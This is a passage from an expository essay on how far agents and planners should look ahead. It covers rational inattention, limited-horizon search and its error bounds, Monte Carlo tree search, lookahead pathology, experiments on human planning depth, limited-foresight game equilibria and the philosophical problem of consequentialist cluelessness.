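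One objection to all these models is that an agent must already know what the ignored information is worth. The manager can safely ignore her second quantity only because she knows its variance is 1. According to Stevens (2022), the theory assumes that "objectively true" probability distributions describe all uncertainty.

If the true variance of the second quantity is 100, the manager who uses her one bit on the first has a loss of 104. She could have reduced it to 41 by using the bit on the second. She may not discover her mistake, because she never looks at the second quantity.

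Maćkowiak and colleagues' example of an employer shows how this can happen. Suppose a good applicant is worth 1 more than leaving the job empty, a bad one is worth 1 less, and each bit of information costs the employer 0.69 in the same units. By the theory's formula, she should hire an applicant without reading the application if she thinks the chance that the applicant is good is at least 73 per cent, and reject it unread if she thinks the chance is at most 27 per cent. If she wrongly believes that only a fifth of the applicants from some group are good, she will reject them all unread. Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge that false beliefs can do extra harm in their theory, because such beliefs distort both what people pay attention to and what they conclude.

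Gabaix answers that fast, unconscious thinking gives people a sense of which factors matter and passes only those on to slower, conscious thought. People do seem to have such a sense, but his answer doesn't explain how it works. He also suggests that people may, at some level, unconsciously know the facts that don't reach conscious thought. If so, they have already taken in those facts and are spared only the work of thinking about them consciously.

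To avoid the regress of deciding how to decide, Gabaix has the agent use a rough estimate of what she loses by ignoring each factor. She needs to know only how a small change in each factor would affect her action when everything else is as usual. This can go wrong when factors interact. Suppose a dry week and a strong wind would each be harmless to someone lighting a bonfire, but dangerous together. Neither one changes what she should do when everything else is as usual, so she would ignore both under this rule.

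Another reply is that these models only describe behaviour. Maćkowiak and colleagues call rational inattention an "as-if model", meaning that people act as if they had solved the problem, however they arrive at their choices. That is enough for an economist who wants to predict prices, but it doesn't help a reasoner decide what to look at, and it gives no reason to think the reasoner could find the best division of attention quickly.

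People learn what deserves attention. A recruiter who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to look at, and a driver knows where to expect road signs. Maćkowiak and colleagues argue that their theory fits repeated decisions like these best, because a person can work out a strategy once and reuse it, or acquire it through experience or evolution. They acknowledge that it fits less well in a sudden emergency, such as when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins out of control.

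Even when people make a decision repeatedly, experience corrects their beliefs only about things they sometimes check. The employer who rejects a group's applications unread learns nothing about the group, however many applications arrive. In a model of a single decision, she has no reason to read them, but if she expects to hire for years, it may be worth reading a few at random to find out how the applicants would perform. If 60 per cent of them are good, a sample of 20 will contain about 12 good ones rather than the four she expected, which should be enough to change her mind. She can sample the applications because she knows they exist.

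## How many steps ahead is it worth looking?

A planner also has to decide how far ahead to look. The woman with the cup chose badly when she looked one step ahead and well when she looked two, but each further step multiplies the number of branches in the consequence tree. Most planning programs therefore stop after a certain number of steps and use an estimate for everything beyond that.

### Searching part of the way

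In limited look-ahead, the planner examines what could happen over the next *H* steps. It uses an *evaluation function* to estimate how good each situation at the end would be, then works backward from these estimates to find the best plan. It takes only the first action of that plan, sees what happens, and plans again from there.

A good evaluation function can reduce the number of steps she needs to look ahead. Suppose the woman scores "at the office with the cup" as 5, because half the cups she has carried to offices ended up in a special bin. Looking one step ahead, she values carrying the cup at −1 + 5 = 4, the same answer she got from two steps. With a perfect evaluation function, one step would always be enough. Some neural networks now play strong chess in roughly this way.

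Many planners also count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward *t* steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for 35 per cent of its size and one thirty steps away for 4 per cent. This makes sense if there is a 10 per cent chance at each step that everything will end, and it keeps the total finite when the future has no last step. As Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the planner takes the first action of the plan that maximises

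$$E\Bigl[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H)\Bigr]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, $s_H$ is the situation at the horizon and $\hat V$ is the evaluation function.

Errors in $\hat V$ can make a planner repeat a bad choice indefinitely, and looking one step further can prevent this. Suppose a tenant pays just under 18 a month for a room, while an identical room next door is free and moving takes no effort. The true value of being in either room is 0, since she can always take the free one, but her $\hat V$ assigns 10 to her own room and −10 to the free one. If she looks one month ahead with $\gamma = 0.9$, staying scores slightly more than −18 + 0.9 × 10 = −9, and moving scores 0.9 × (−10) = −9. She therefore stays, and does the same every month, so her discounted losses add up to almost 18/(1 − 0.9) = 180. If she looks two months ahead, moving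 now scores −8.1 and the best plan that starts with staying scores about −26, so she moves at once.

The tenant's case is the worst possible one for a single step. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of the evaluation function, a planner that looks one step ahead loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, a known result that *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) restates. Efroni and colleagues point out that looking *H* steps ahead amounts to looking one step ahead with an evaluation function that *H* − 1 steps of search have already improved. Each of those steps shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$. Putting the two facts together gives

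$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma^H \varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit on the loss is 180 at one step, about 70 at ten and about 8.5 at thirty. But if the tree has ten branches at every step, the number of endings grows from ten at one step to $10^{10}$ at ten and $10^{30}$ at thirty. Halving the evaluation function's error lowers the limit as much as searching nearly seven steps further, which would take several million times as much work.

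The number of steps needed depends heavily on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the planner would have to look about 540 steps ahead to bring the limit down to 8.5. Without discounting, the formula gives no limit, so it is of little use to someone who thinks distant consequences matter as much as near ones.

The actual loss may be far smaller, because only errors that favour one option over another cause a loss. If the tenant overrated both rooms by 10, the errors would cancel and she would move after looking one month ahead.

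Programs often learn their evaluation function from experience while they use it to search, and Efroni and colleagues found that this can make its estimates less accurate. In the usual method, the program picks actions by looking *h* steps ahead, then updates its estimates using the rewards from *m* steps of following those actions, plus its old estimate of what comes afterwards. In a case they constructed, one update multiplies the largest error by $\gamma^m + \gamma^h$, which is 1.71 when $\gamma = 0.9$, *m* = 1 and *h* = 2. If the program instead starts the update from the improved values that its search has already produced, the error shrinks to at most 0.81 of its former size, provided that the starting estimates meet a mild condition.

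### Spending effort unevenly

Looking equally far along every branch wastes most of the work on moves nobody would make. Monte Carlo tree search, which the game-playing program AlphaZero used, searches the promising branches more. Each trial starts at the present position and follows the moves that currently look most worth trying until it reaches a position not yet in the search tree. The program adds that position to the tree and evaluates it, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or with an evaluation function. It then updates the average result of every move along the path. After thousands of trials, it typically plays the move it has tried most often.

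The program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. In the best-known version, UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, each move gets the score

$$\text{average result} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where *N* is the number of trials from this position, *n* is the number that used this move, and *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose move A has won 48 of 80 trials and move B has won 8 of 20. With *c* = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88, so the program tries B next, although B has done worse so far. If B keeps winning at the same rate, A's score will be higher again after about five more trials.

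The tree therefore grows deeper in some places than in others, and no one has to set a single horizon. The method works well when the early trials of a move are a fair guide to its worth. It can fail when one good continuation is hidden among many bad ones, since the program may abandon the move before finding it. In a world like Kearns and colleagues' combination lock, the program has no reason to search one branch more than another.

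### When a deeper search chooses worse

Not every extra step improves the choice, even though the bound falls as *H* grows. The tenant could make a good choice by luck when looking one step ahead and a worse one when looking two steps ahead. Chess programs provided an early example, which the programmer Hans Berliner named the *horizon effect* in 1973.

Suppose a chess program is bound to lose a bishop, worth three pawns, in four half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). A program that searches four half-moves ahead finds the capture. It also finds a way to offer a pawn that the opponent must take first, which delays the capture by two half-moves. The loss of the bishop is now beyond the four half-moves it searches, so this line appears to lose only one pawn instead of the equivalent of three. The program gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop as well. If it had searched only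 two half-moves ahead, it wouldn't have found the threat and would probably have kept its pawn.

Searching deeper moves the horizon, but the program will still favor moves that delay a loss until it falls beyond the horizon. A better remedy is to extend the search wherever the position is unsettled, such as during an exchange of pieces. Shannon recommended in 1950 that programs apply the evaluation function only to fairly quiet positions. This approach handles captures and checks, but it can miss a slow threat developing in a position that looks quiet.

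A more surprising failure doesn't depend on delaying moves. Nau (1980) proved that there are infinitely many game trees on which deeper search makes the choice "more and more random". The programs he had in mind use *minimax*, which takes the highest score at the program's own turns and the lowest at the opponent's, on the assumption that each player picks the best move. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), early analyses found that this procedure amplifies the errors in the scores.

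In a small game invented for illustration, each player chooses between two moves each turn, so looking ahead one move by each side leads to four end positions. The evaluation function labels each end position as won or lost for the program and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently for each position. The program counts the present position as won if it has a move after which both of the opponent's replies lead to end positions labelled "won".

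If all four end positions have the same true value, the search corrects most mistakes. The program misjudges the present position 4 per cent of the time when all four are won, and 2 per cent of the time when all four are lost. Now suppose each of its moves allows one reply that wins for the program and one that loses. The present position is lost, because the opponent will choose a reply that loses for the program, but a single mistake about either losing end position makes it look won. The program misjudges the present position 17 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if it applied the evaluation function directly to that position.

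This is why the similarity of neighbouring positions matters. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found that deeper search does most harm when there are many moves at each turn, when nearby positions differ greatly in value, and when the evaluation function gives only a few distinct scores. More moves mean more chances for one of them to look good by mistake. With few distinct scores, many moves tie, and the program has to choose among them arbitrarily.

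Most real games don't show this effect. A chess player who is a rook ahead is usually still ahead a move later, so neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. Deeper search was one of the main reasons for the success of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nau and colleagues did find the effect in some parts of chess and in variants of kalah, a game played with seeds and pits. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) argues that the effect disappears from the mathematical analysis once the evaluation function's errors are modelled realistically, with scores on a continuous scale. The theorems are correct, but they describe trees unlike those of most games people play. Nobody has shown how similar neighbouring situations are in the consequence trees of ordinary decisions.

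### Planning from little data

So far we have assumed that the planner has the correct rules and that only its evaluation function contains errors. Outside games, it usually has to estimate from experience what its actions do. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when experience is scarce, a planner may do better with a shorter horizon than the one over which its performance is judged, even with unlimited computation.

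Suppose action A gives an immediate reward of 1 and action B gives none. Each then leads either to a good situation worth 10 or to a bad one worth 0. The true chances are even for both actions, so A is better by 1 on average. A planner that looks two steps ahead and estimates the chances from two trials of each action will choose B 31 per cent of the time, because B happened to lead to the good situation more often in those trials. A planner that looks only at the immediate reward always chooses A. With 200 trials of each action, the two-step planner chooses B only about 2 per cent of the time.

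The short horizon isn't always better. If B leads to the good situation 70 per cent of the time, B is worth 7 and A is worth 6. The short-sighted planner then always wrongly chooses A, while the far-sighted one correctly chooses B 47 per cent of the time after two trials and about 98 per cent after 200.

Jiang and colleagues explain the general pattern as *overfitting*, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real features of the world. They control the horizon with the discount factor $\gamma$, since a planner with a low $\gamma$ gives little weight to distant rewards. If the planner counts only immediate rewards, and these are known and not tied, only one policy can be best, however the planner estimates where actions lead. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could turn out best. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and by their theorem at least 256 of them can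 be best when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The more policies that could be best, the more likely it is that a poor one looks best by luck. This is the same tradeoff between bias and variance as in the commuter's estimate of her journey time.

They tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems of this size, measuring performance by rewards discounted at 0.99. The planner learned from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. On average, the best discount factor for planning was well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. The pattern also held in almost all of the problems individually, though random problems may not resemble real ones.

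The same thing happened with an accurate simulator when the planner could run it only a limited number of times. On RockSample, a standard test problem, UCT did best at an intermediate depth, and the best depth grew as the number of runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then to 100,000. A deeper tree spreads the same runs over more branches, so each estimate is based on fewer runs.

Their theorem also bounds the loss, but the bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 in the random problems, the part of the bound due to short-sightedness alone is 98, although no policy can be worth more than 100. They suggest choosing by experiment instead. The planner sets aside part of its data, plans with the rest at several discount factors, and keeps the one whose plan does best on the part set aside. In their tests, this came close to the best fixed choice at every amount of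 data.

Another explanation is that small errors in a model accumulate when a planner chains many predictions together. *HaM-World* (2026) gives this explanation for recent results with *world models*, neural networks that learn to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. In its tests on four simulated control tasks, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the usual 6, and planning took three to five times as long. The planner observed the real situation again after every step, so it didn't need accurate predictions 20 steps ahead.

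It is harder to show in general that accumulated errors favour a short horizon. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the error bound to planners whose model is wrong. In that bound, the model's errors build up over the steps of a single plan. But if the evaluation function can take any value that the rewards could add up to, the model's contribution to the bound is the same at every horizon, while the evaluation function's contribution falls as the horizon grows, so the bound gives no reason to stop early. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because the bound is only an upper limit, but it does suggest that the harm from accumulated errors depends on the particular model and task.

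When the model is accurate, the only benefit of looking fewer steps ahead is that it saves computation, and how much reward it loses depends on the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and of how actions change the state that keep this loss small.

### How far people look ahead

People can't reliably report how many steps they consider, so psychologists infer it from what people choose, how long they take and where they look. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied which possible sequences of moves people leave out when they plan. They asked 46 volunteers to plan two to eight moves between six boxes, using two keys, and to win as much as possible. Some moves incurred a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group, but a gain of 140 could often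 be reached afterwards.

Participants tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as it reached the large loss. This did no harm in the group that could lose 140, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. But it reduced winnings in the group that could lose 70, since a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 leaves a profit. Participants in that group still seemed to stop just as readily. They could accept the loss when only three moves remained, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem.

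A model in which people examined every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of their choices. The best model predicted 91 per cent. It assumed that people sometimes stopped at random points, that they stopped more often after a large loss, and that they were drawn to boxes that had paid well in the past. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than at other points.

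Simple dislike of losses could produce similar choices, so Huys and colleagues fitted models in which losses could weigh more than gains. Participants weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily, but including the cutting off of branches still improved the fit. Huys and colleagues call this cutting a reflex because participants didn't adjust it to how much they lost by doing it, though with only 15 or 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest adjustment.

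A rule like this saves work, but it may skip steps that are worth considering. Callaway et al. (2022) compared people with a planner that is penalized for each look ahead and chooses where to look by the value of computation, including what later looks might reveal. Computing this planner's exact strategy takes a lot of computation even for a small task.

In their task, a participant chooses a three-move route through a web with 16 hidden rewards, each equally likely to be −10, −5, +5 or +10. Clicking on a place reveals its reward and starts a three-second delay. In the basic version, people can click only on places next to the start or next to one they have already revealed. There are eight possible sequences of moves but more than 2.7 billion sequences of clicks, so we can tell very little from someone's route about how they planned it.

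Across four experiments, people's clicks were broadly consistent with the optimal planner. No single rule of thumb, such as stopping at a fixed depth or accepting the first good-enough route, explained their behaviour everywhere. People used such rules where they worked well and changed their approach when the structure of the task changed. But they tended to examine places in the order they would reach them, even when this wasn't the best order.

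This is encouraging evidence that people can adapt how they plan, at least when looking means clicking. Clicks let the experimenters see each look, but they also change the task, because the person doesn't have to imagine or remember the outcome and the experimenters set the delay. The comparison can show how people choose what to look at when each look takes three seconds, but it doesn't measure how much effort an ordinary thought takes.

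Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied deeper planning in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using a game in which two players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about $10^{16}$ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to memorise. They fitted a model to each player's moves. The model scores positions by their features, searches the most promising lines of play first, drops poor ones, and sometimes overlooks a feature. *Depth* here means the length of the line that the model rates best for both sides.

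Thirty people who played five sessions against a computer planned about one move deeper in the last session than in the first. Their Elo rating, the measure of playing strength used in chess, rose by about 90 points. According to the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points, fewer oversights for 46, and better judgement of positions for none. One thousand users of a mobile game showed the same increase in depth, but they also got better at judging positions, perhaps because they started out worse at it.

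Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, relate these results to an old debate about whether experts mainly search further ahead or mainly recognise more patterns. The laboratory results support search, but noticing a feature on the board is also a kind of recognition, and better attention contributed more points than greater search depth did.

The estimated depth was usually four to six moves, more than participants said they planned. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that the later moves in such a plan may be quite vague, and that the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled. The estimate therefore depends partly on the model's stopping rule.

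The model was also tested on evidence it hadn't been fitted to. Its predicted thinking times had an average correlation of 0.35 with the real ones. For ten players whose eye movements were recorded, the squares the model searched had a correlation of 0.54 with the squares the players looked at. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. When they had more time, their estimated depth rose, as it should if it reflects real planning, but they didn't play any better and seemed to overlook more features.

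Thinking time alone can't measure how many steps ahead someone looks, because a long pause can also mean that they are comparing more moves or hesitating. A fitted model can distinguish these possibilities, but how well it does so depends on its assumptions. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* tests how complete the four-in-a-row model is. It uses neural networks trained on a very large number of human moves to estimate how well any model could predict those moves.

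Estimates of how far ahead chess players look depend heavily on the method used to measure it. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classic studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another study in which grandmasters averaged 13.8.

Eluchans and colleagues asked whether people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. Participants traced a path on a phone to collect every gem in a grid without crossing the same point twice. They had 60 seconds for each of 90 problems. Always heading for the nearest gem solved some problems but led to a dead end in others, where the player had to plan a path through up to eight gems at once. The researchers compared the first path each person tried with the paths of eight computer planners, each looking a different number of gems ahead.

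In every group of problems, the shallowest planner that could solve them was the best match for people's behavior. People apparently planned only as far ahead as they needed to, from one gem to eight. The experiment doesn't show how they knew how far to plan. They may have seen at a glance that a grid was difficult, or they may have planned a little further each time a path looked blocked. The analysis covers only 65 of the 160 people, those who attempted at least 80 problems, and they may have been unusually keen.

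People may look fewer steps ahead when a game is unfamiliar. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) proposes that they imagine quick rounds of play with little search. It compares this account with an "expert" model that searches about five moves ahead, a depth based on the four-in-a-row players after hours of practice.

### Players who each see a few moves

In a game, how far it is worth looking also depends on how far the other player looks. Ordinary game theory assumes that both players can reason to the end. In *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, the economist Philippe Jehiel (1995) replaced this assumption with an equilibrium for players who take turns and have limited horizons. Each player forecasts the next few periods, and the number of periods can differ between players. Each then chooses the action with the highest average payoff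 over those periods, and in equilibrium the forecasts are correct.

Suppose two neighbours share a garden and take turns deciding whether to work or shirk. Each choice lasts until that neighbour's next turn. In each period, both get 5 if both work and 3 if both shirk. If only one works, the worker gets 0 and the shirker gets 6. A neighbour who looks one period ahead always shirks, because shirking earns 6 instead of 5 if the other is working and 3 instead of 0 if the other is shirking.

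Now suppose both look two periods ahead and each expects the other to copy. If the other is working, working brings 5 + 5 = 10 and shirking brings 6 + 3 = 9, so working is better. If the other is shirking, working brings 0 + 5 = 5 and shirking brings 3 + 3 = 6, so shirking is better. Copying is therefore the best choice, and the forecasts are correct. Neighbours who start out working will keep working. But if each expects the other to shirk whatever happens, shirking is best and those forecasts are also correct. Looking further ahead therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

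Jehiel proved that such equilibria always exist when each player has a finite number of actions, and that play in them eventually repeats in a cycle. A longer memory does not change which equilibria are possible. A few years later, in *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, Jehiel (2001) found that limited foresight can lead players to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the garden.

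Jehiel (2018) explains that the players know the whole game tree but don't know how others will react in the distant future, so they rely on forecasts of the near future, including their own next actions. This fits people who have dealt with each other often enough to know what usually happens next. It fits strangers less well, because they haven't learned each other's reactions and their forecasts may be wrong even one step ahead.

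*Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) adds uncertainty about how far the opponent can see, in games that end after a known number of moves. A player may be unable to see the end of the game and also unsure whether the opponent can. The best move against someone who sees two moves ahead may be a blunder against someone who sees four, so the player has to weigh both possibilities.

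## What should an agent do about consequences it cannot foresee?

Discounting later rewards limits the harm done by a poor estimate of what happens beyond the planning horizon. But many moral theories don't allow discounting, since a death in 200 years seems as bad as a death tomorrow. On those theories, most of what matters about an act may be consequences too far ahead for anyone to search or reliably estimate.

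The problem is most obvious for *consequentialism*, the family of moral theories on which whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Objective consequentialism holds that the right act is the one whose consequences will in fact be best, while subjective consequentialism holds that it is the one with the highest expected value, given what the agent believes. Other moral theories face the problem too, because any plausible theory gives consequences some weight (Greaves 2016, *Cluelessness*).

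### A standard of rightness and a method of deciding

The best lottery ticket to buy is the one that will win. This standard ranks the tickets correctly, but nobody can use it to choose one. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics of utilitarianism had confused a standard of this kind with a procedure for making decisions. They objected that people run into practical difficulties, or even paradoxes, when they try to apply the theory to real situations. Bales replied that these difficulties don't show that the theory's account of what makes acts right is false. Kawall defended the ideal observer in much the same way.

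Railton (1984), in *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality*, answered the charge that consequentialism defeats itself by alienating people from their personal commitments. If a man visits a sick friend only because he has calculated that this will do the most good, the friend might reasonably be hurt. On Railton's view, a consequentialist can visit simply because he likes his friend, as long as he would change his way of life if he found that it did more harm than good. Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that this readiness to change is itself alienating, because whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on the conditions under which someone would end it, not only on his motives while it lasts.

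The distinction also affects how we judge honest mistakes. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug that all the evidence favours, and the patient dies of an allergy nobody could have detected. On the objective view she acted wrongly but doesn't deserve blame, while on the subjective view she acted rightly. According to Forschler (2009), in *Truth and Acceptance Conditions for Moral Statements Can Be Identical*, Railton objected that the subjective view leaves no gap between a moral statement being true and our being justified in accepting it. Science has such a gap, because good evidence can support a false theory, but Forschler denies that moral statements need one.

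### Two levels of moral thinking

R. M. Hare's detailed theory tries to combine a consequentialist standard with a different method for making everyday decisions. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) groups it with Railton's theory as "indirect utilitarianism". At the critical level, a person reasons as much like Hare's all-knowing archangel as she can. At the intuitive level, she follows simple principles, such as keeping promises, that were approved in advance through critical thinking.

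The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that critical thinking requires assessing both a principle's *observance utility* and its *acceptance utility*. The first is the good that comes of people actually doing what the principle requires, and the second is, roughly, the good that comes of people intending to do so. These can differ greatly because people are ignorant and deceive themselves. Hare thought a rule that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway might have a higher observance utility than a simple prohibition, but a lower acceptance utility, because would-be adulterers are good at persuading themselves that a marriage is already over.

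Suppose someone will be tempted to lie 100 times. Ten of the lies would each do 5 units of good, and the other 90 would each do 2 units of harm. If she followed it perfectly, the rule "lie only when it helps" would produce 50 units of good (its observance utility), compared with 0 for "never lie". But if she accepts the flexible rule, she may also talk herself into 40 of the harmful lies, for a total of 50 − 80 = −30. She would then have done better to accept the strict rule, provided that she would have kept it.

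Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie objected that one person can't easily think at both levels. If she knows that "never lie" is only a way to get good results, she will be tempted to drop it whenever a lie seems useful. Hare answered that a military commander can think about tactics, the overall aim of victory and the general principles of war at the same time. The encyclopedia replies that this fits rules of thumb, which a commander drops when they stop helping, whereas Hare wanted principles that a person would be troubled to break even when she was right to break them. Williams added that a moral response is a way of seeing a situation, and that a person can't see the situation that way while regarding her response as a mere means.

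The objection seems strongest against a person who reconsiders her principles while tempted. She can reduce this danger by reviewing them only at quiet times, much as Bratman's planners do not reconsider most of their intentions. Someone still has to work out which principles have good results. Experience can help with lying, because people have seen the effects of many lies, but nobody has observed how today's lies will affect the 23rd century.

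### Must we be able to do what we ought to do?

Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, argues that objective consequentialism violates this principle because it requires us to produce the best consequences available, which we can't do.

The claim that we can't bring about the best consequences seems paradoxical, since the best available act is by definition one we can perform. Howard-Snyder compares the problem to playing chess against Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion. Some sequence of legal moves would defeat him, and nothing stops her from playing it, but she can't beat him because she doesn't know which moves to make. Finding the act with the best consequences over the rest of history is at least as hard. On her account, someone can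 do a thing only if choosing to do it would make success likely. The tennis player Pete Sampras can serve an ace against most opponents, although he sometimes fails, but she can't beat Karpov because choosing to would make almost no difference to her chances.

An opponent might insist that if Howard-Snyder did beat Karpov at chess, this would prove that she could. She answers that people are about as unlikely to guess which acts are best as she is to beat him, so on the opponent's view she would put the odds against the theory being true at roughly a billion to one.

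Erik Carlson replied with the example of a safe that has a ten-digit combination. Someone who doesn't know the combination can still dial any ten digits, including the right ones, so in one sense she can open the safe. But this sense of "can" is so broad that anyone who can type can also write a paper explaining how to cure a disease that no doctor yet understands, and we don't blame people for failing to write it.

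A more promising reply is that objective consequentialism requires the particular act that happens to have the best consequences, such as dialling 448-961-5237, rather than requiring the agent to "produce the best consequences". The agent can certainly dial that number. Qizilbash (1999) says in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment* that this is the chief defence of the theory and that Howard-Snyder doesn't take it seriously enough. She had objected that the theory would then become an enormous list of duties with nothing in common, such as one person's duty to play a certain chess move and another's to take two steps to the left. But the duties do have something in common, because each act would have the best consequences. That explains why they are duties, even if it doesn't help anyone identify them.

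Howard-Snyder defended her argument in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999), and the reformulation hasn't satisfied everyone. Qizilbash thinks that other arguments based on "ought implies can" still discredit the theory, and that they also raise problems for subjective consequentialism. Andrić argues that the reasons for accepting the principle also count against these duties. If it is unfair to demand that someone open a safe without the combination, it seems about as unfair to demand that she dial ten digits she has no reason to pick.

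The reformulation frees objective consequentialism from contradiction. But it leaves the person at the safe with no better idea of what to dial, so it defends the standard without giving a method for deciding what to do.

### Lenman's argument

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman turned ignorance of the future into an argument that consequentialism is false. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set it out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

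1. Acts that affect who will be born usually have enormous consequences that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most morally important acts affect who will be born, and a great many trivial acts help to cause acts that do.
3. So the foreseeable consequences of all these acts are a tiny part of their actual consequences.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
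5. So if consequentialism is true, it is nearly impossible to tell whether most of these acts are right.
6. Hitler's starting the Holocaust had a huge effect on who was born, so if consequentialism is true, it is nearly impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly.
7. But it is perfectly clear that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

Greaves shows how little it takes to affect who is born. Suppose she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point on their journeys at a different time, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a consequence of helping the old lady. Small differences in the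 weather are amplified in the same way, which makes long forecasts unreliable.

One could resist the argument by counting fewer things as consequences. In everyday speech, we often treat another person's free choice as breaking a chain of causes, so we might not call a murder a consequence of selling the steak knife used in it. But according to the notes, consequentialists don't usually care who caused what. The reasons to help people in a famine seem equally strong whether a drought or a corrupt government caused it.

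Other replies accept our ignorance but deny that it refutes the theory. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. We may be unable to prove that this world is as we think, but few people conclude that it doesn't exist. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's article, argues similarly that the question of what matters is more basic than whether we can reliably track it. Like Bales's reply, these are reasonable defences of a standard, but an agent who must act now needs something more.

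Step 4 is false of subjective consequentialism, which ranks acts by expected value. Lenman expected people to fall back on expected value as a method of deciding. He objected that a consequentialist could justify the method only by showing that it actually produces the best results, which nobody can know. According to the notes, expected value might instead be the standard of rightness, with its own justification. The standard would still have to give a sensible answer when almost all the consequences are unforeseeable.

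### Do distant consequences fade or cancel out?

J. J. C. Smart thought that remote consequences soon approach zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond", which would mean an agent could safely ignore them. G. E. Moore had suggested something similar, more cautiously, in 1903. Greaves finds the idea implausible because even a walk across the road can affect who is born. One child's life can easily make more difference than the walk itself, and the number of people whose existence depends on the walk tends to grow with each generation.

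Distant effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly, even if each is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose the immediate benefit of helping the old lady is worth 1, and helping also has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The later effects will typically add up to around 80 in one direction or the other, because the typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of effects. The chance that they add up to exactly zero is less than 1 per cent. The chance that helping turns out better than not helping is therefore only about 50.4 per cent.

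The later effects cancel in expectation, even though they are unlikely to cancel in fact. Each has an average value of zero, so the expected advantage of helping is still 1. Similarly, if two sealed envelopes contain unknown, randomly chosen sums of money and one has an extra pound clipped to the outside, that envelope is the better choice, even though it will turn out to be worth less almost half the time. The MIT notes make a similar point about lives, which don't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

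In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) also thinks Lenman is too pessimistic, for reasons drawn from statistics. We have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and we can recommend strategies based on those patterns.

Lenman objects that cancelling in expectation relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf, and we know nothing about the colours. The probability that the book is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten different colours.

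Greaves agrees that the principle is false if it applies to every way of dividing up the possibilities, but argues that some restricted version must be true. Almost everyone gives heads a probability of one half when they know nothing about a coin. Medical statisticians often start from similar "flat" assumptions, and someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about a test result. Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction. But the principle looks safe to apply to the case of the old lady, because for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does.

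### When the reasons don't balance

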